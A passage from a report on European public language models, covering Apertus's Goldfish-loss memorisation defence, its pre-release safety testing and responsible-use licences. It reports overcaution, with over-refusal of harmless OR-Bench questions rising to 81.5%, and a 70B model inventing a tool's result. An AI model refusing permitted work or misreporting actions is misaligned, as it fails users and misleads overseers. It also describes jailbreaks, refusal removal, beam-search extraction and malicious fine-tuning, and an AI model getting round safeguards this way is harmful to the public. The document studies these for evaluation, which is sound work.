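where P is the probability that the model gave to the actual next token, xᵢ, after processing all the tokens before it. A probability of 1 adds nothing to the sum, while a probability of 0.01 adds about 4.6. The loss is lowest when the model predicts every token with near certainty, and for a passage that appears often enough, this amounts to memorising it. Hans and colleagues calculate that a model which gives each correct token a probability of 99.9% will reproduce 256 tokens without an error 77% of the time.

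The Goldfish version leaves some tokens out of the sum:

Goldfish loss = −(1/M) Σ Gᵢ log P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁).

Gᵢ is 0 if token i is masked, meaning left out of the loss, and 1 otherwise. M is the number of unmasked tokens. The model still uses masked tokens as context for predicting later ones, so it learns from complete sentences, but training never corrects its predictions of the masked tokens themselves. If a user later prompts it with the start of the passage, it has to guess each masked token, and after a wrong guess the rest of the text usually departs from the source.

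In Apertus, a hash function converts the 50 tokens before each position into a random-looking number between 0 and 1, and the program masks the token at that position if the number is below 1/50. This masked about 0.3 trillion of the 15 trillion training tokens.

In a simplified example, each word is one token, the hash uses only the three previous words, and the program masks a word when the hash value is below 0.25. The sentence is "The lighthouse keeper wrote a long letter to his sister", and the hash values are invented.

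| Previous three words | Hash value | Next word | Counts in the loss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lighthouse keeper | 0.62 | wrote | Yes |
| lighthouse keeper wrote | 0.81 | a | Yes |
| keeper wrote a | 0.44 | long | Yes |
| wrote a long | 0.13 | letter | No |
| a long letter | 0.90 | to | Yes |
| long letter to | 0.35 | his | Yes |
| letter to his | 0.07 | sister | No |

The model never learns from this sentence that "letter" follows "wrote a long", no matter how many times it trains on it. It might write "report" instead and continue with a different story.

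The same passage always gets the same mask because the hash value depends only on the previous tokens. A news agency's story may appear on fifty sites under fifty headlines, but once the shared text has run for 50 tokens, the program masks the same words on every site. A random choice would mask "letter" in one copy and count it in the next, and the model would eventually learn the whole sentence. (The Apertus report describes the mask in one place as randomly sampled for each batch, but the algorithm it publishes uses a fixed hash.)

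Apertus masks far fewer tokens than Hans and colleagues did in their main experiments, where they left out one in three or one in four. A 500-token passage has about ten masked tokens at the Apertus rate. Suppose that the model predicts each of the others with 99.9% probability and guesses the masked ones correctly half the time. Its chance of reproducing the whole passage is then

0.999^490 × 0.5^10 ≈ 0.0006,

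compared with about 0.61 without masking. If the masked words are so predictable that it guesses 95% of them, the chance is about 0.37. The method therefore protects unusual writing much better than formulaic writing.

### Tests on planted passages

Hans and colleagues first tested the method under extreme conditions, training a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model 100 times on the same 100 Wikipedia articles. The model memorised 84 of the articles word for word when trained with the ordinary loss, and none when one token in four was masked.

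The Apertus test was closer to normal training. Hernández-Cano and colleagues planted passages from Project Gutenberg, a library of out-of-copyright books, between 1 and 128 times in the pretraining data. They gave the finished models between 50 and 5,000 tokens of a passage and compared the models' next 500 tokens with the original. Their main score, Rouge-L, measures how much of the original appears in the model's output in the same order, with gaps allowed. A perfect copy scores 1, while unrelated passages score about 0.18 because most English texts share words such as "the" and "and".

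These are the averages for the 70-billion-parameter model when it received 500 tokens of each passage:

| Times planted | Overlap, always choosing the likeliest token | Overlap, with some randomness | Longest exact run, with some randomness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.178 | 0.175 | 5 tokens |
| 1 | 0.184 | 0.178 | 5 tokens |
| 16 | 0.184 | 0.177 | 5 tokens |
| 128 | 0.188 | 0.180 | 6 tokens |

The team ran the test with some randomness because the model tended to repeat itself when it always chose the most likely token, and a model that repeats itself gets a low overlap score whatever it has memorised. With randomness, the text was nearly as varied as the originals and the overlap stayed just as low.

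This is a strong result, but it doesn't show how much of the effect is due to the Goldfish objective, because nobody trained a second Apertus 70B with the ordinary loss. The planted passages were also spread thinly, which may have given the model time to forget them. A passage that appeared 128 times in the first 9 trillion tokens came up about once every 70 billion tokens. Some evidence suggests that forgetting isn't the explanation. Among the most-memorised passages, the model reproduced those planted earlier better than those planted later, although the two sets contained different texts.

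*Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025), which the Apertus team lists among its related publications, provides the missing comparison in a smaller experiment, with models trained from scratch using either the ordinary loss or the Goldfish loss. After 128 exposures, the 8-billion-parameter model with the ordinary loss scored above 0.95 on most passages, while the Goldfish models stayed below 0.4. These models trained on only 83 billion tokens, so each repeated passage appeared far more often in their training than in Apertus's. The Goldfish loss clearly helped, though 0.4 is well above the level for unrelated text.

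Masking tokens during training had little effect on test performance. On standard tests, the 8-billion-parameter Goldfish model did slightly better than its ordinary counterpart on nearly every task, and the 1-billion-parameter one did slightly worse on several. Masking removes only 2% of the predictions that the model learns from.

### Why famous texts got through

Of the 10,672 planted passages tested, 22 scored 0.7 or more, excluding tables, recipe lists and similar text, which a model can score well on by learning the format. All 22 came from much-copied works, including the Bible, Shakespeare's plays, Keats's poems and the US Constitution. The web data already contained many slightly different copies of these works, so the model had seen them far more than 128 times.

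Hernández-Cano and colleagues blame differences between copies of the text. Suppose a second website puts a line break after "wrote" in the lighthouse sentence. The three tokens before "letter" are now the line break, "a" and "long", which give a new hash value. If that value is 0.58, "letter" counts in the loss, and the model learns the word from the second site even though it was masked on the first.

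In Apertus, changing one token can alter which of the next 50 tokens are masked. The planted Gutenberg passages had a line break about every 21.5 tokens, so every 50-token window contained at least two. A web version without those breaks shares no window with the Gutenberg version, so the two sets of masks are unrelated. The chance that a token is masked in both is 1/50 × 1/50, or one in 2,500. A 500-token passage would have ten masked tokens in each version but, on average, only 0.2 in both.

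The 22 failures don't matter legally because the works are out of copyright, but the overall failure rate of 0.2% is a poor guide to the risk for famous modern texts. Most of the planted passages were presumably obscure, and the team planted identical copies, which are the easiest case for the hash. The team didn't report what share of the much-copied works failed.

News agency stories are probably better protected than the Bible, because web pages rarely break lines in the middle of a paragraph. But an editor may change a word, or a site may insert a caption or a link to another story, and each change can alter the masks that follow. The opening is also weakly protected, because the hash needs 50 tokens of the story, or about 37 words. An opt-out filter also tends to miss republished articles, so both safeguards are weak for them.

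Song lyrics look harder to protect by masking tokens during training. Dozens of sites may carry the same song with different line breaks, and some write out the chorus each time while others write "(2x)". A short chorus may even get different masks within one copy, because a different verse comes before it each time. Lyrics are also often repetitive and easy to guess. A court may object to quite short extracts, since the EU Court of Justice held in 2009 that copying 11 words can be enough if they express the author's own creativity. Apertus leaves about 37 words between masked tokens on average, so an 11-word extract can fall between them. The nine lyrics in the Munich case would therefore test Apertus better than most of Project Gutenberg.

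Developers could reduce the problem by standardising the text before they hash it. Hans and colleagues recommended this in 2024, giving soft hyphens and non-breaking spaces as examples, but the published Apertus algorithm has no such step. A shorter window would also help. With the 13-token window that Hans and colleagues used, about 40% of the positions in a Gutenberg line would have no line break in their window, so their mask could stay the same in a version without line breaks. If the window is too short, however, the model may never learn to complete common phrases. In Hans and colleagues' example, a model trained with a seven-token window might always omit the last word of "the Los Angeles Department of Water and Power".

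### Independent evidence and other developers

No fully independent test of the method seems to exist. The largest test outside Switzerland is in *Democratizing AI* (2025), which shares several authors with the original Goldfish paper. The researchers continued training models with 70 billion and 405 billion parameters on Wikipedia pages, and exact copying fell to about the level for pages the models had not trained on. They masked half of all tokens, 25 times the Apertus rate, so their result only weakly supports the Swiss settings.

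A determined attacker may also extract more training text from a model than an ordinary user would. Hans and colleagues tried beam search, which follows many possible continuations at once and can get past a masked token by trying several candidates. Their model resisted the attack when they had masked one token in three, but the attack recovered more text as they masked fewer. The Apertus team reports no test of beam search, and anyone who downloads the weights can run it. Hans and colleagues state that their method offers no guarantees. They also found that someone who already has a text can often still tell whether a model was trained on it, which might help an author prove a claim.

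Few comparable figures exist for commercial open-weight models. In 2025, researchers from Stanford, Cornell and West Virginia University tested Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on whole books, giving it 50 tokens at a time. For about 42% of the first Harry Potter book, the model had at least an even chance of producing the next 50 tokens exactly, but it had memorised much less of most other books. These figures can't be compared directly with the Apertus scores, because the researchers used a different measure and a very famous book. Running the same test on Apertus would give a fair comparison.

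Other public projects may not know that the method exists. An interviewee from one consortium told Drabczyk and Tarkowski that the consortium assumes there is no definitive answer on whether models memorise training data, and no way to train them to memorise less. The experiments contradict both assumptions, and Hans and colleagues published theirs two years before the interview study came out. The consortium knew of a tool from Ai2 that compares a model's output with its training data, but thought it would need a database of opted-out works to be effective, and nobody has built such a database.

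Apertus is the only one of these public projects known to use the Goldfish objective, and no funder is known to have asked for it. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice commit to technical safeguards against infringing output, but Swiss AI has not signed and its team adopted the method voluntarily. Since the method has little downside, a funder could reasonably ask other projects to use it and to publish results for widely copied texts as well as obscure ones.

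## What safety tests are done before release, and can they stop one?

A model can help someone commit fraud or give a patient dangerous advice even if it never recites its training text. Developers test for this with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions scored automatically, and with red-teaming, in which testers try to draw out harmful answers. Funders rarely require either, and the AI Act's safety duties don't apply to any public model released so far, so public projects mostly decide for themselves which results would stop a release.

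### The Apertus benchmarks

The Apertus team has published the fullest record of its safety tests. Hernández-Cano and colleagues tested the first version on three benchmarks for bias and toxic language. BBQ contains questions that invite a stereotyped answer. ToxiGen tests whether the model recognises veiled insults against groups of people, and RealToxicityPrompts tests whether it writes something offensive when given the start of a text to continue. Apertus rarely produced toxic text, but it was worse at recognising it than every open-weight company model in the comparison.

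HarmBench measures whether a model carries out harmful requests, such as help with cybercrime, harassment, or chemical and biological weapons. Testers put some requests plainly and wrap others in jailbreaks, which are prompts that people have written to get around a model's refusals. A second model then judges whether each answer does what the request asked. The score is the percentage of requests that succeed, so lower is better. These are the team's 2025 results:

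| Model | Developer or backer | Overall | Plain requests | Jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroLLM 22B (preview) | EU-funded consortium | 8.0 | 5.3 | 8.5 |
| Qwen3 32B | Alibaba | 12.0 | 11.6 | 12.1 |
| Salamandra 7B | Barcelona Supercomputing Center | 14.5 | 10.3 | 15.4 |
| OLMo 2 32B | Ai2 | 22.5 | 9.7 | 25.1 |
| Apertus 70B | Swiss public institutions | 31.9 | 10.3 | 36.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Meta | 38.8 | 24.7 | 41.6 |
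| Teuken 7B | German economics ministry | 45.3 | 53.3 | 43.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Google | 49.4 | 29.1 | 53.5 |

The overall score gives jailbreaks five times the weight of plain requests. For Apertus 70B,

(10.3 + 5 × 36.2) ÷ 6 ≈ 31.9.

It therefore mainly measures resistance to jailbreaks, a goal the Swiss team had decided not to pursue. On plain requests, Apertus did about as well as OLMo 2, Salamandra and Qwen3, and much better than Llama or Gemma.

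Public funding doesn't predict a model's score. Public models in the full comparison range from 6.0 (a smaller EuroLLM) to 45.3 (Teuken), and company models range from 10.6 (an older Qwen) to 51.1 (Hugging Face's SmolLM3). A low score can mean either that a model refused harmful requests or that it was too weak to carry them out.

The team's fifth benchmark, LinguaSafe, covers five kinds of harm in 12 languages and counts serious failures more heavily. Lower scores are better. Averaged over the five kinds of harm, the 70B model scored between 46.6 in Bengali and 48.9 in Thai, with English second worst at 48.8. Such even results are surprising, since safety training tends to work less well outside English. But the scores look worse than the 21 to 45 that Hernández-Cano and colleagues give for other open-weight models on a slightly different measure.

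LinguaSafe is a limited test of a Swiss model because it covers none of the country's four national languages: German, French, Italian and Romansh. At least part of it also tests whether the model can pick unsafe prompts out of a list, but a model may recognise a dangerous request and still answer it.

### Checks by hand

The team also questioned the first Apertus models by hand about weapons, military tactics, medical falsehoods and private individuals, and tried to use them for propaganda in smaller languages. For the weapons questions, it disabled refusals in a copy of the model to test what the model knew. Parts of the answers were worrying, but the team judged the answers no more useful than other sources people can quickly find.

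The medical prompts contained false premises, such as one that asked why wine baths cure colds. Apertus mostly resisted these premises, but less reliably in smaller languages. Its LinguaSafe scores were similar across languages and did not show this weakness. The team decided this should not block the release, because Apertus did significantly better than other open-weight models.

To assess the risk of propaganda, the team checked whether common detection tools could recognise the model's output as machine-written. The tools could, so the team considered the risk sufficiently reduced. This is weak reassurance, because few people run a social media post through a detector before believing it, and a propagandist can edit the text first. The team also found more convincing evidence: in the smallest languages and dialects, the output contained enough mistakes for a human reader to notice.

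Hernández-Cano and colleagues concluded that nothing they found "would have warranted the delay of the model release". They did not publish a standard for what would warrant a delay.

### What changed in Apertus 1.5

The second version had a more formal process. EPFL describes a "blocking" manual review of every release candidate, in which a bad enough result can stop the release. The reviewers worked in English, German, French, Italian and Serbian. They chose Serbian because it is a less well-resourced language with many speakers in Switzerland. They again tested copies without refusals alongside the normal models.

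Outside organisations also received early access. Orange Cyberdefense Switzerland, a security company, tested whether the models could help hackers. Spiez Laboratory, the federal institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical threats, and the defence ministry's Cyber-Defence Campus also took part. Both are independent of the developers but are part of the Swiss state.

The reviewers again found that the copies without refusals could produce realistic-looking weapons instructions, but that none contained enough information to work on its own or went beyond what is available on the web. Orange Cyberdefense found that the models were of limited use to attackers, and much less useful than other common open-weight models. EPFL does not report Spiez Laboratory's findings separately.

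The benchmark results are mixed:

| Test | 8B, version 1.0 | 8B, version 1.5 | 70B, version 1.0 | 70B, version 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench (lower is better) | 35.2 | 26.5 | 31.9 | 29.1 |
| Toxic continuations in several languages (lower is better) | 4.7 | 7.9 | 3.7 | 7.0 |
| BBQ (higher is better) | 65.2 | 67.6 | 68.6 | 80.5 |
| ToxiGen (higher is better) | 70.4 | 81.8 | 62.5 | 86.8 |

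Part of the improvement on ToxiGen may come from a change in measurement. The 2025 report gave the first 8B model a score of 80.2, while EPFL now gives it 70.4. The new 8B model gains 11.4 points over the newer figure but only 1.6 over the older one. The larger model improves clearly on either baseline.

As the models' HarmBench scores fell, EPFL found that they also refused far more questions from OR-Bench, a set of harmless questions that resemble harmful ones. The 8B model refused 3.6% of the hardest questions after the first stage of post-training and 81.5% at release. For the 70B model, the figure rose from 2.9% to 67.6%. Some of these questions are reasonable to refuse, so EPFL treats the figures as a trend and not as exact error rates.

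Ordinary users therefore bear much of the burden of the added caution, while people with a jailbreak can often avoid it. The model may well refuse a nurse's legitimate question because it sounds alarming. The released 8B model carried out only 1.3% of HarmBench's plain requests but 31.5% of those that used a jailbreak, and known jailbreaks can be copied from the web.

When Swiss AI released the models in July 2026, it listed the safety benchmarks on the download page but promised these figures for a later technical report, which appeared in October. The report's list of all the benchmarks used omits LinguaSafe and also MultiJail, a jailbreak test named on the download page. It does include another red-teaming set covering eight languages.

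### Was there a threshold?

A test can stop a release only if someone has the power to act on the result and knows what counts as failure. EPFL partly meets both conditions. Its safety and security lead wrote a recommendation, which went with the full manual review to whoever made the release decision. EPFL does not say who that was. It says a single risk could block a release if it was likely and severe, but it has not publicly defined "likely" or "severe".

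The team keeps its manual criteria private because they could help malicious users, but it offers the review report on request. Secrecy makes sense for detailed questions about weapons, but less so for criteria on health advice or false claims about private people, which would help an attacker little. A developer can also publish the threshold and keep the questions secret.

Without published criteria, outsiders can't tell whether the team set a limit in advance or decided afterwards that the results were acceptable. Its stated reasons suggest that it judged the models by comparison with others. In the review of health advice, the models reliably warned users about harmful remedies, except in Serbian. EPFL says it went ahead because this was an improvement on other commonly used open-weight models. It gives the same kind of reason for accepting the results on false claims about private people.

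Comparing a new model with existing ones makes some sense, because holding back Apertus would achieve little if people could download something equally harmful elsewhere. But each release becomes part of the baseline for the next, so a series of models could become steadily more dangerous without any of them failing the test. A fixed limit avoids this problem. If the limit is too sensitive to publish, the team could deposit it with Spiez Laboratory before testing begins, and the laboratory could later confirm that nobody had changed it.

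Unfinished tests didn't stop the release either. EPFL planned to use INTIMA, a benchmark on emotional attachment to chatbots, but did not complete it in time. It tested for help with suicide and self-harm only partly, through HarmBench, and left out its manual results because it could not be sure they measured the right thing. It did not specifically test financial, legal or electoral advice. EPFL deserves credit for publishing these gaps, but the list also shows that it put the release schedule ahead of complete testing.

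Outside testing did lead to a fix before release. A month before launch, about 50 engineers from 15 organisations tried the models to see whether they were ready for use. One company, OnPrem.ai, found that a faulty setting let the 70B model invent the result of an action it had requested from another program, and the team corrected the setting. This was more a technical fault than a safety finding, but it suggests that early access for outsiders is worthwhile.

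### Should deployers provide the safeguards?

Anyone with a model's weights can train its refusals away, so Hernández-Cano and colleagues reasoned that refusals can't be the main protection against dangerous knowledge. For the first version of Apertus, they therefore relied on filtering the training data and did not pursue resistance to jailbreaks, which they left to "guardrails in production". Whoever runs a chatbot on the model has to add programs that check users' questions and the model's answers.

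The premise is correct, and EPFL's own tests on copies without refusals depend on it. The team also had reason to worry about usefulness, as the later OR-Bench results show. A deployer also knows more about its users. A hospital and a school need different filters, and each can update its own without waiting for a new model.

The data filters, however, were meant to protect people from abuse and intrusion, not to remove weapons-related knowledge. In their peer-reviewed paper, Hernández-Cano and colleagues describe a toxicity filter that removed the most toxic 5% of documents in each of nine languages. A calmly written chemistry text passes this filter, as well as the opt-out and personal-data filters. On WMDP, a multiple-choice test of weapons-related knowledge, EPFL reports 56.7% for Apertus 1.5 70B and 57.1% for Llama 3.3 70B, where guessing would give 25%. The filtering therefore left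 Apertus with about as much of this knowledge as Llama, but much of it is ordinary science, so the score doesn't show that the model is dangerous.

More targeted filtering can work. In 2025, researchers from EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute removed text about dangerous biology from a small model's training data, and extensive attempts to retrain the model taught it little about the subject. The model could still use such information when given it, for example by a search tool. A public project whose developers distrust refusals has more reason than most to try this method.

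Leaving safeguards to deployers also fails when the deployer is the person misusing the model. Someone who runs Apertus on a private computer to write scam messages won't install a filter against scams. External filters mainly protect the users of responsible services. Neither they nor built-in refusals do much against a determined attacker, but refusals do offer some protection in casual use, mainly by stopping people who don't try to get around them. That refusals can be removed is a poor reason to give up this protection.

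Small organisations may also struggle to find good filters in their own language. Hernández-Cano and colleagues describe a user who asked for an English translation of a Portuguese dialogue that began with a rough threat. An OpenAI moderation tool did not flag the Portuguese request, but its violence score rose by 0.9 out of 1 when it checked the English translation. A Romansh or Serbian service would probably face larger gaps, and wide language coverage is one of the main reasons to choose Apertus.

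Open models can have stronger built-in resistance to harmful requests. EPFL measured a HarmBench score of 1.6 for Qwen3.5 9B, a newer and similarly small model from Alibaba. Anyone can still remove its refusals, but a town council that installs it unmodified starts with more protection. EPFL does not report how many harmless requests Qwen3.5 refuses, so it is unclear whether the stronger resistance comes with more unnecessary refusals.

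EPFL seems to have partly changed its original position. It says the new models' safety behaviour comes most directly from a final stage of training on the project's charter, a public list of principles for the model's behaviour. Only the 8B model went through that stage. The more capable 70B model was released without it and scored slightly worse on HarmBench.

### Other public projects and state testers

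Soofi has so far left safety for later. Droste and colleagues evaluate only the base model's abilities in English and German and how efficiently it runs. This is defensible because a base model has no refusals to test, and OpenEuroLLM made the same choice with Prelude. But any dangerous knowledge enters during pretraining, so a test for it, such as WMDP, would be as informative for a base model as for a chatbot.

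The Polish PLLuM team describes a separate module that corrects and filters the model's output, so it has built part of what the Swiss team leaves to deployers. The module protects only people who use the full system, not those who take just the weights. Ai2 reports safety scores for its post-trained OLMo models. The Barcelona centre released an early chat version of Salamandra with a warning that it had not trained the model to avoid sensitive topics. The Salamandra model in the Swiss comparison nevertheless scored better on HarmBench than Apertus.

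EuroLLM's good result may not carry over to related models. EPFL also tested models on harmful requests that include images. EuroVLM-9B, an image-reading model from the group that made EuroLLM, complied with 52.1% of them, compared with 28.5% for Apertus 1.5 70B and 18.0% for Google's Gemma 4 12B. A developer who adds image input to a model therefore has to test it again.

Several governments have set up institutes to test AI models. In 2025, institutes including those of Japan, Singapore and South Korea jointly tested two companies' open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. The aim was to improve testing methods. Both models were already public, so the results could not have stopped their release. The exercise does not show whether these institutes, or India's, test models that their own governments fund. The Swiss laboratories, by contrast, had access while the developers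 could still decide against a release.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

The most demanding test of an open model by a private developer came in August 2025, when OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss. Its researchers tested how dangerous a capable attacker could make the model after release, using a method that *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) calls malicious fine-tuning. They trained one version on tasks related to creating biological threats, with access to a web browser, and another on hacking competitions.

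This is a harder test than removing refusals, which shows only what the model can already do. Further training can add to that. The Swiss review therefore gives a lower estimate of what a skilled and well-funded attacker could get from the weights. However, OpenAI's estimate may overstate what is likely to happen in practice, because few attackers have its training tools.

OpenAI also had a threshold before testing began: the "High" capability level in its safety framework, which in biology means roughly that a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. An internal advisory group reviewed the results and, according to OpenAI, concluded that even the maliciously trained versions did not reach that level. Those versions also performed worse than o3, an OpenAI model that was also below "High" and available only through the company's services.

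In a second part of the assessment, OpenAI compared gpt-oss with other open models, much as the Swiss team did with Apertus, to judge whether the release would significantly advance what open models can do in biology. It concluded that the release would not, because on most tests at least one existing open model came close to the maliciously trained version of gpt-oss. OpenAI also used a fixed limit, which would still apply if other open models became more dangerous.

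METR (2025), an outside non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method using an early draft of the study and other information from OpenAI. It did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights. OpenAI made that decision itself, as the Swiss universities did for their own models.

In July 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed the release of gpt-oss to allow more safety tests, and the weights came out a few weeks later. A short delay is weaker evidence that tests can stop a release than a cancellation would be, but the Swiss project has no similar public example.

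OpenAI is unusual among private developers. Meta tested whether small teams could plan chemical or biological attacks better with Llama 3 than with an internet search, and found no significant difference. Many smaller companies publish only benchmark scores or nothing. Apertus's testing record is fuller than theirs but falls short of OpenAI's for gpt-oss in biology and cybersecurity.

### Do weaker models need less testing?

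The Swiss team could reply that OpenAI's test suits frontier models, meaning those among the most capable in the world, and that Apertus is far behind them. Federico Magnolfi of the company Artificialy told Swissinfo that the first Apertus was about two years behind the best American models at launch. Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, says in EPFL's announcement of version 1.5 that it is "not about competing with frontier models from private companies".

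The manual review of Apertus 1.5 considered an attacker making a weapon at home. It left out biological and nuclear weapons because, according to EPFL, they need specialised equipment or materials, and testing for them matters more for frontier models. OpenAI, by contrast, made biology one of the two main subjects of its tests.

There is a good argument for testing weaker models less. Someone planning an attack will choose the most helpful model available, and stronger open-weight models than Apertus are free to download. A large study of malicious fine-tuning would take a public project's money and researchers' time, and would probably confirm that attackers already have better models. A smaller first check, such as comparing the model's scores with those of existing open models, may be enough to decide whether a fuller study is worth doing.

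That argument depends on a gap that may not last, and on other developers having released their models responsibly. It also concerns relative ability, while the harm a model can do depends on its absolute ability. In July 2025, OpenAI began treating ChatGPT agent as "High" in biology as a precaution. If public models stay two years behind, they would reach a similar level around mid-2027. This date is rough because it relies on one person's estimate of the gap, but Swiss AI plans at least two releases a year and could reach that level within its next few releases.

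A model can also be behind others in general but ahead in a particular skill. EPFL asked bilingual annotators to rate translations from German into Sursilvan, a variety of Romansh, without telling them which model had produced each one. Apertus 1.5 8B scored 77.1 out of 100, EuroLLM 22B scored 3.5 and Mistral's Ministral 3 8B scored zero. Someone producing propaganda in Romansh would therefore have a reason to choose Apertus over those two, so comparing it with other models does little to rule out this risk. Influence operations in small languages deserve more thorough testing than a check with free detectors.

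Weaker models can be more dangerous when the harm comes from mistakes. On a test of short factual questions, Apertus 1.5 70B gave a false answer 59.6% of the time, compared with 54.0% for the first version. The models' warnings about harmful health advice were least reliable in Serbian, whose speakers may have few other open models to choose from. Projects that expect public offices to use their models probably need tests of medical, legal and crisis advice more urgently than tests of weapons knowledge.

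The case for lighter testing is weakest for EUROPA, the winner of the Frontier AI Grand Challenge, because if the consortium builds a frontier model, it can no longer argue that attackers have better models available.

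## Should the licence restrict how the model is used?

Anyone who has a model's weights can train away its refusals, but the developer can still forbid harmful uses in writing. A responsible-use licence does this by adding a list of forbidden uses to an otherwise free licence. Most European public projects have instead chosen Apache 2.0, which has no such list.

### How a responsible-use licence works

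The best-known example from a public project is the licence for BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters. An international research collaboration called BigScience trained it on Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer. The licence, which BigScience (2022) dated 19 May 2022, has three main elements:

1. Anyone may use, adapt and share the model for free, including for business.
2. Nobody may use it, or any model derived from it, for 13 listed purposes.
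3. Anyone who shares the model, or runs it as a service for others, must bind the recipients to the same list.

Suppose a university adapts BLOOM for Breton and a company runs a chatbot on the result. The university can choose its own licence for the adapted model, but that licence must include the 13 restrictions. The company must also include them in its terms for the chatbot's users. The same applies if someone uses BLOOM's answers to train a second model to imitate it, because that model is a derivative under the licence.

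Some of the 13 restrictions cover conduct that is illegal almost everywhere, such as exploiting children. Others forbid things that are usually lawful, such as using the model to give medical advice or interpret medical results, or publishing its text "in any context" without saying that a machine wrote it.

Apache 2.0 also requires people to pass some things on, but only a copy of the licence and notices about authorship and changes.

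### From BLOOM to Apache 2.0

BigScience first considered banning commercial use. As Jernite, Talat and colleagues explain in *Social Context of LLMs* (2022), the group dropped the idea because commercial use was hard to define and often had little to do with the risk of harm. It restricted specific uses instead, drawing partly on a draft of the AI Act. These restrictions apply only to the model, and the source code has an Apache 2.0 licence, according to the project's technical paper, *BLOOM* (2022).

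Many people then asked whether BLOOM was open. According to the RAIL Initiative's *BigScience Open RAIL-M License*, this confusion led to a new name, Open RAIL (Responsible AI License), for licences that allow free use and sharing but forbid a list of uses. BigScience also published a general version for other developers, and the image model Stable Diffusion adopted a variant of its terms.

In 2023 the American non-profit Ai2 tried something more elaborate. Ai2 planned to sort its models and datasets by risk and give each class its own licence:

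| | Low risk | Medium risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use and adapt it internally | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Share the original | Yes | No | No |
| Share adapted versions | Yes | Yes | No |

All three ImpACT licences listed forbidden uses. Anyone who shared an adapted version also had to publish a short report on how they had made it and what it was for.

Ai2 had planned to use these licences for its OLMo models, but it released the first OLMo weights under Apache 2.0 in February 2024. The newsletter Interconnects noted at the time that only the training dataset, Dolma, had an ImpACT licence. Two months later Ai2 replaced it with a permissive data licence that requires attribution. Ai2's *Making a switch* (2024) explains that researchers had found unexpected uses for Dolma, such as predicting what closed models had trained on, and needed more flexible terms. Under the ImpACT licence, a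 model trained on Dolma counted as a derivative of the dataset, so anyone who shared such a model had to pass on the restrictions.

Ai2 made the change for the convenience of researchers. It did not report that anyone had misused the data or that the restrictions had failed to prevent misuse, so the episode is better evidence that such terms deter users than that they are ineffective.

### How common are these licences?

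About 40,000 models and software projects had responsible-use licences by the end of 2023, according to *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2024). The share of models with these licences had risen from almost nothing to over 20% in 18 months.

A later study, McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues' *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (2025), examined 1.7 million models on Hugging Face. Only 38% of them, nearly 650,000, stated a licence. The study found responsible-use licences on 12.1% and open-source licences on 61.5%. These must be percentages of the models that stated a licence, since 61.5% is more than 38%. That makes about 79,000 models with responsible-use licences.

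McDuff and colleagues describe this as growing adoption. The number of models seems to have grown, but the share apparently fell by about two-fifths, unless the two studies counted differently. Danish Contractor, a co-author of the later study, also worked on BLOOM's licence, so it is not a neutral assessment of such licences.

The count is also a poor measure of how many developers prefer restrictions, because the thousands of people who have adapted Meta's Llama models all have to keep Meta's terms.

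### What can restrictions achieve?

A licence gives the developer a legal claim that may not otherwise exist. If a company in a country with no AI law uses a model to score people by their social behaviour, the developer can object that the licence forbids it. A licence can also apply to later users of the model, which EuroHPC's ban on military use does not.

Restrictions can also discourage misuse without a lawsuit because, the RAIL Initiative argues, the developer could always decide to enforce them. This is plausible for companies whose lawyers read licences, but much less so for anonymous scammers. According to McDuff and colleagues, PEReN, the French government's centre of expertise on digital regulation, prefers very open models whose licence "does not allow unethical usage".

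EU law now bans some of the uses that a licence might restrict. Two of BLOOM's restrictions closely resemble the AI Act's bans on social scoring and on exploiting vulnerable people, which apply regardless of the licence. A European developer therefore gains less from such terms than BigScience did in 2022, although a licence still applies outside the EU.

### Can anyone enforce them?

A developer first has to discover the misuse. A model running on a private computer sends nothing back to its developer, and people can rarely tell which model wrote a piece of text. McDuff and colleagues, who support these licences, write that tools for tracking whether users obey them are "severely lacking". They suggest that hidden marks in a model or its output could help one day, but even then, universities and small organisations would struggle to monitor users.

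It may also be unclear who can sue. Mitchell (2023), in *Open RAIL M Unclear*, imagines a company that improves a BigScience model and a harasser who uses the improved version to abuse someone online. The victim, BigScience and the company might each have a claim, or the company might have a duty to act. The general licence does not settle this. BLOOM's licence has a further problem because it identifies the developer only as "the participants of BigScience", a collaboration of about a thousand people.

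Licences also differ in what happens after a breach. BLOOM's licence grants an irrevocable copyright permission and has no general clause for ending it after a breach, though a court might still treat a forbidden use as infringement. Ai2's ImpACT licences were clearer. They gave users 30 days to fix a breach, after which Ai2 could end their rights and name them on its website.

Copyright may be a weak basis for enforcing a licence's restrictions. The legal scholars Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson have argued that model weights may not qualify for copyright protection, because a computer produces them. If so, a developer could rely only on contract, and someone who got a copy from a third party may never have agreed to the contract.

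There is little sign that licence restrictions on use are enforced. Courts had not tested them by May 2025, according to McDuff and colleagues. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) reports that only three of ten leading developers disclosed how they enforced their use policies. In 2024, researchers with links to the Chinese army described a military tool they had built on an early Llama model. Meta said this broke its policy, but it could not take the weights back.

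### Vague terms and deterred users

Restrictions burden honest users even if nobody enforces them. BLOOM's licence forbids generating information for use in "immigration or asylum processes". Read literally, this would stop an office like Ticino's migration service from translating a residence form. The examples in the same clause, such as predicting that someone will commit fraud, suggest that BigScience meant something narrower. But a cautious official would still have to get a lawyer's opinion or choose another model.

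The duty to disclose machine-written text also drew an objection from a user in *Community feedback on the BLOOM Responsible AI License*, a discussion that BigScience opened on the model's page. The duty has no exception for trivial uses, so someone who used BLOOM to polish a birthday message would apparently have to tell the recipient.

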